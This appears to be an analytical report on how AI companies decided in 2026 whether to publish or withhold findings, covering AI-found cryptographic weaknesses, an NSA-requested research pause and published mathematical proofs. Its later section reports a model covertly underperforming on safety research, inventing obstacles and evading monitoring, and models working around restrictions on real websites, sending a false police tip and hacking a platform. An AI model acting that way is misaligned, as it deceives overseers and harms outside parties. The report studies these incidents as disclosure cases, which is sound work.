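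The best-known measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers from Stanford and other universities score companies out of 100 on what they disclose about training data, computing power, testing and use. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition used revised criteria and a different list of companies, so the fall may overstate how much less companies disclosed.

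The index mainly covers released models, so a company could score well by describing its training data without disclosing that an internal model had escaped its test environment. Under the amendments to SB 53, developers send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, so the public does not see these either. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in its letter that companies had not been fully open about such incidents with unreleased models.

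Counts of published safety research also leave out unpublished studies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Nobody outside the companies knows how many studies they finished but did not publish. If a company published 20 of its 25 safety studies one year and 25 of 50 the next, its count would rise by a quarter while the share it published fell from 80% to 50%.

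### Do safety methods move with people?

Studies of non-competes suggest that engineers carry know-how between companies, so safety researchers probably carry safety methods too. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. But no study seems to have measured what knowledge people brought with them when they moved.

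The clearest example of a safety technique spreading through job moves is a way to train a model on people's judgements of its behaviour, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published in 2017. One of them, Dario Amodei, later left OpenAI with several colleagues to found Anthropic, which used and extended the method. Another, Jan Leike, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. Their experience probably helped the method spread, but anyone could have read the paper, so it is unclear how much the moves mattered. The method also made chatbots far more useful, so it was as much a commercial technique as a safety one.

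Some safety practices have spread quickly without needing anyone to change jobs. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published comparable frameworks by May 2024. Publication works well for written policies, but job moves should matter more for what researchers don't write down, such as which tests a model learned to recognise or which attempts to correct its behaviour failed. Confidentiality clauses cover much of this knowledge and usually make no exception for safety, even though a company would often lose little if a rival copied its safety tests.

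A researcher could use the difference between British and Californian law to test whether departing staff take safety methods with them. They could compare safety staff who leave Google DeepMind in London, where a non-compete may keep them from joining a rival for months, with those who leave Google's offices in California, where it normally cannot. If staff do take methods with them, rivals that hire from California should start using Google's unpublished tests sooner than those that hire from London. But someone inside the rival company would have to say when it began using the tests, and that person has probably signed a confidentiality agreement too.

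## Decisions in 2026 to publish or withhold what AI found

Confidentiality agreements restrict an AI company's staff, but the company itself may publish almost anything its models find. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decided whether to publish security weaknesses, mathematical proofs and evidence that their own models had misbehaved. In each case the company's staff had run its own model, so the company controlled the result whether or not it was patentable. Because ownership was much the same in every case, comparing the cases helps to show what else affects the decision to publish.

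### Weaknesses in cryptography

Banks, websites and messaging services protect data with cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a useful amount of time. A weakness in the mathematics helps anyone who learns of it, including thieves and foreign governments. One company can't fix it with a software update, because everyone who uses the affected method has to switch to another.

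Some of the weaknesses that AI models found in 2026 posed no such danger, and the companies published them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), posted on 28 July, described two that affected no system in use. One was in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that the US standards agency, NIST, was evaluating. Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) reports that experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the flaw, and that the model, working largely on its own, found it in about 60 hours. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme.

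In early November Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with human cryptographers, had found cheaper ways to attack RSA encryption that uses 1024-bit keys. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that standards bodies have advised against keys that short for years and that longer ones remain secure.

Anthropic took more care with a set of results on lattice cryptography, the basis of new standards meant to withstand future quantum computers. It gave drafts to the US government and to several outside cryptographers, who received them on 16 November, and published four papers on 30 November. The same day, the cryptographers released the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which concluded that the new attack was far slower against the current standards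 than known attacks and advised everyone to keep moving to those standards.

The companies handled weaknesses in widely used cryptography differently, withholding the details. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, the government's code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that the discoveries were theirs. Researchers at each company had found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

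| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew the details |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Anthropic published two attacks that affected no system in use | Everyone |
| From the summer | Companies talked privately with the government about their progress | Companies and officials |
| Early November | Google DeepMind announced its work on 1024-bit RSA | Not limited to officials |
| 16 November | Anthropic shared its lattice papers | Several outside cryptographers |
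| 30 November | Anthropic published the lattice papers | Everyone |
| 2 December | The government warned of weaknesses in current cryptography | Companies and officials |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the findings were theirs | Companies and officials |

Outsiders can't check how promptly the companies acted, because the companies are withholding the dates. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the private talks began in the summer and that the companies had not broken any encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. If the companies already knew of the weaknesses then, the public heard about them several months later. But the early talks may have been about the models' general progress in the mathematics.

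The official warnings were also hard to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the three agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA, in a separate notice that day, described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both could be true if the danger is serious but some years off. A bank deciding how much to spend on replacing its systems would want to know whether to give more weight to the seriousness or the delay.

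### Rumours and proof

People speculated about AI companies' discoveries while the details were still secret. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the companies were withholding important cryptographic discoveries, according to the timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Three days later, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) gave a reason to suspect that they were not. Aaronson turned out to be broadly right, but neither he nor Cook could have settled the question at the time.

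By 30 November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing claims that someone had broken RSA-2048, a much stronger form of encryption than the one Google DeepMind had studied (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). The rumours had been building for two weeks. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes the claims about RSA as false. The group of outside cryptographers had announced itself only on 29 November (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*), so few people knew whom to ask.

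Companies can make a withheld finding more credible without revealing it. In March Google's quantum computing researchers reported an attack on the cryptography behind most blockchains that needs fewer computing resources than earlier ones, and refused to release the method. They published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without learning the method behind it (Okoth, 2026, *Google Builds a Quantum Attack on Crypto Encryption, But Won't Publish It*). Anthropic and OpenAI offered no such proof in December, perhaps because it would have required naming the algorithm. The main outside evidence for their claim is that the government acted on it.

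### Coordinated disclosure

Most researchers who find security flaws in software now use coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally allows 90 days. Without a deadline, a maker could leave the flaw in place for years while the researcher kept quiet.

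Cryptographic weaknesses don't fit this procedure well because no single maker can repair them. Anthropic and OpenAI instead told the government, which told everyone to switch cryptographic methods. The two companies had planned to switch their own systems over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

Someone might have reason to publish a warning without the method. Suppose, for example, that attackers would need 12 months to find a weakness on their own, and users would need 18 months to switch once they heard of it.

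| What the company does | Users finish switching | Attackers have the method | Months of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything at once | Month 18 | Month 0 | 18 |
| Publishes a warning and withholds the method | Month 18 | Month 12 | 6 |
| Stays silent until the first attack | Month 30 | Month 12 | 18 |

The warning gives the best result here, but attackers would also learn from it that there is something to find. If that cut their search to six months, the danger would last 12 months. The figures also depend on users believing the warning and starting to replace their systems at once. They may put that off if the systems still work and they can't check the reason for replacing them.

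Neither the companies nor the government has given a date for releasing the methods. In software, a deadline limits how long the company can delay, but there is no such limit here. The companies say the replacement methods do not share the weakness, but other cryptographers might also need the details to check this.

Telling the government first also matters because the NSA can have reasons to keep a weakness quiet. It protects American systems but also breaks other people's codes, whereas a program's maker usually wants its flaws repaired. In this case the NSA warned the public sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei, who praises the cooperation as proactive.

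### The pause that the NSA requested

The NSA also asked the companies to pause AI-powered cryptography research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report in Geo News based on two anonymous sources, said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all done so. One source said Anthropic's pause dated from October. VandeHei thought it unclear whether every company had complied. Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause in their joint statement, and defended testing models for cryptographic abilities as a way to give defenders time.

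The agency is considering rules that would go further, including security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work and a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. If they were, they would be the strictest US limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and eventually failed to control the use and export of encryption programs.

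Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, makes the best-known case against slowing the research. She shared the 2012 Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She accepts that researchers should take care over when and how they disclose discoveries that threaten systems in use, but she objects to slowing discovery itself. People trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and she argues that nobody can expect mathematics to stay within one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in cryptography, but experts without that interest make the same point. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not.

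In the example above, if a pause delayed the company's discovery by two months while attackers kept working, users would finish switching in month 20 and the danger would last eight months instead of six. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. Two months would be most of that lead, though the gap in cryptography may be different from the general gap between models.

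The argument for a pause is that companies' discoveries can leak. VandeHei reports that officials feared China could steal the work. If thieves could take a result as soon as a company had it, each new discovery would give attackers the method sooner. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said the government was right to decide how companies do this research and who sees the results. Which side is right depends mostly on how well the companies guard their findings and how close foreign researchers are to the same results, and outsiders know little about either.

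### Patent secrecy orders in the Second World War

The US government has forced inventors to keep their work secret before, and economists can now measure some of the effects. During the Second World War, the patent office placed secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications. An order stopped the office from examining the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing for a patent abroad. Officials used the orders most in radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and lifted nearly all of them when the war ended.

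In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross compared the programme's secret patents with similar patents that had escaped an order. He used the citations they eventually received to measure how much later invention built on them. The secret patents led to less follow-on invention, and their owners found it harder to bring the inventions to market. But the programme also seems to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended.

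Officials chose applications for inventions with military uses, not a random sample, which weakens the comparison. Interest in some of those inventions would have fallen after 1945 anyway. But radar and synthetic materials had large civilian markets after the war, so secret patents in those fields might have been unusually influential if they had been published earlier.

The orders are useful here because inventors still owned their inventions and lost only the power to reveal them. As with DuPont's mice, the amount of later research depended on access.

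The government can still issue secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, and inventors can ask for compensation for any losses. But these orders apply to patent applications, and people are unlikely to apply for a patent on a weakness in a mathematical method. This may be one reason the NSA has relied on requests, which need no published rule and give the company no obvious route to compensation or appeal. Wartime inventors could also expect secrecy to end with the war, whereas competition over AI has no such endpoint.

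### Mathematical proofs

OpenAI has been much more open about mathematics. By October it had released a list of 376 mathematics papers, and Birch thought it conspicuous that none were about cryptography. On 24 November it published solutions to two more problems. The researcher Sophie Huiberts called them the two big open problems in optimization in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026).

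Both results concern linear programming, a way of finding the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to supply 50 shops from three warehouses. One is a strongly polynomial algorithm, meaning that its number of arithmetic steps stays within a fixed power of the problem's size, however many digits the numbers have. The other is a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture by OpenAI's model. The plans that satisfy the limits form a shape, and the conjecture held that a fairly short path along its edges always connects any two corners. Gil Kalai, a mathematician who had worked on the conjecture for many years, announced the disproof in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026).

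Outsiders can check these results better than any of the others described here. The Hirsch disproof passed Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before. A human expert still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the conjecture, but that takes much less work than checking the whole argument.

OpenAI also gave up little by publishing. Businesses already solve linear programs quickly with older methods, and a better worst-case guarantee does not necessarily make software faster. If the algorithm proves useful in practice, OpenAI will have given up only a head start, since it could hardly have patented the mathematics. In return, it drew mathematicians' attention and publicly demonstrated what its model could do.

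### Unwelcome findings about models

Companies have less obvious reasons to publish evidence against their own products. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research and did not disclose that it was doing so. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

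OpenAI linked the gap to the model's ethical doubts about the work, which included tasks such as teaching models to evade monitors. The company said openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. Its monitoring mostly missed the behaviour, and it did not find the exact cause. An outside team could run similar paired tasks on OpenAI's public models, but only OpenAI can examine the training that produced the gap.

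The finding also complicates the idea that an AI model, unlike an employee, has no reason to keep something from its owner. A company that owns everything its model produces can still get less than the model could have produced. Assignment clauses cover only work that was done, so the company would need better tests to detect the shortfall.

In its report of 9 October 2026, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites run by outsiders, including US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

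In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the police system marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A rule requiring reports within 15 days of discovery would not have shortened whatever part of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip.

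In an earlier, similar incident in July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged in an August report that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In both incidents another organisation had evidence on its own computers, so the companies could not count on keeping the events secret, though they could choose how much to explain.

### Ownership, commercial value or danger

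The table sets the main cases side by side. In all of them the company that ran the model controlled the finding.

| Finding | Who could decide to publish | Likely cost to the company | What outsiders could check | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in unused or outdated cryptography | The company | Low | The published work | Published |
| Weaknesses in widely used cryptography | The company, after consulting the government | Attacks on its own systems, worried customers | Almost nothing | Confirmed a warning and withheld the details |
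| Linear programming and the Hirsch conjecture | OpenAI | Low | The proofs | Published |
| GPT-6 Astra's weaker safety work | OpenAI | Doubts about a leading product | Similar tests on public models | Published |
| Claude's actions on real websites | Anthropic, though the sites could also speak | Public criticism | Records held by the sites | Published after a delay |

The decision fell to the company because it owned the findings, but ownership doesn't explain why it published one and withheld another. Commercial value explains a little more. The mathematics brought prestige and would have been hard to sell, so there was good reason to publish it. Commercial value would also explain the stricter review of "strategic" papers that the press reported at Google DeepMind. But if it were the only consideration, companies would hide embarrassing results, and OpenAI and Anthropic published some.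 They may have thought that candour would earn trust, or that the story would come out anyway.

The danger of publishing a finding best explains Anthropic's decisions in the cryptography cases. Anthropic published its attack on HAWK, sent the lattice papers to experts before publishing them, and withheld the weaknesses in widely used methods, so its caution grew with the number of people a finding could hurt. The government's growing involvement can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic published the lattice papers in late November, after the reported pause had begun.

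When a model misbehaves, the danger is a reason to publish the evidence. Instructions for breaking encryption mainly help attackers, but a report that monitoring missed a model's poor work helps other companies improve their monitoring. Both count as safety-relevant information, so a policy of withholding whatever is "dangerous" could hide the reports that others need most. It would help to ask whether each part of a finding does more for people trying to cause harm or for people trying to prevent it, and to publish the parts that mainly help prevention even when the rest has to stay secret.

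This evidence comes from a few cases at three companies, and the companies themselves reported most of them. They also judged how dangerous their own findings were. A firm that wanted to keep a discovery secret for commercial reasons could call it a security risk, and outsiders would see no difference.

Selection is an even larger problem. Suppose one company publishes every embarrassing finding, while another publishes only those that outsiders could discover. Both would have reported the Philadelphia tip and the attack on Hugging Face, so neither incident helps distinguish the two companies. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra is better evidence of voluntary openness because the results came from its internal tests, although staff who had noticed the behaviour might have disclosed it anyway.

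Gross could study wartime secrecy orders because the patent office recorded every one and later released the inventions. No one keeps a similar record of what AI companies find and decide not to publish. A company could create one by giving an independent auditor a sealed, dated entry for each significant finding, to be opened after a fixed number of years. Researchers could then count the findings the company withheld and see which were dangerous, which were valuable and which were only embarrassing.
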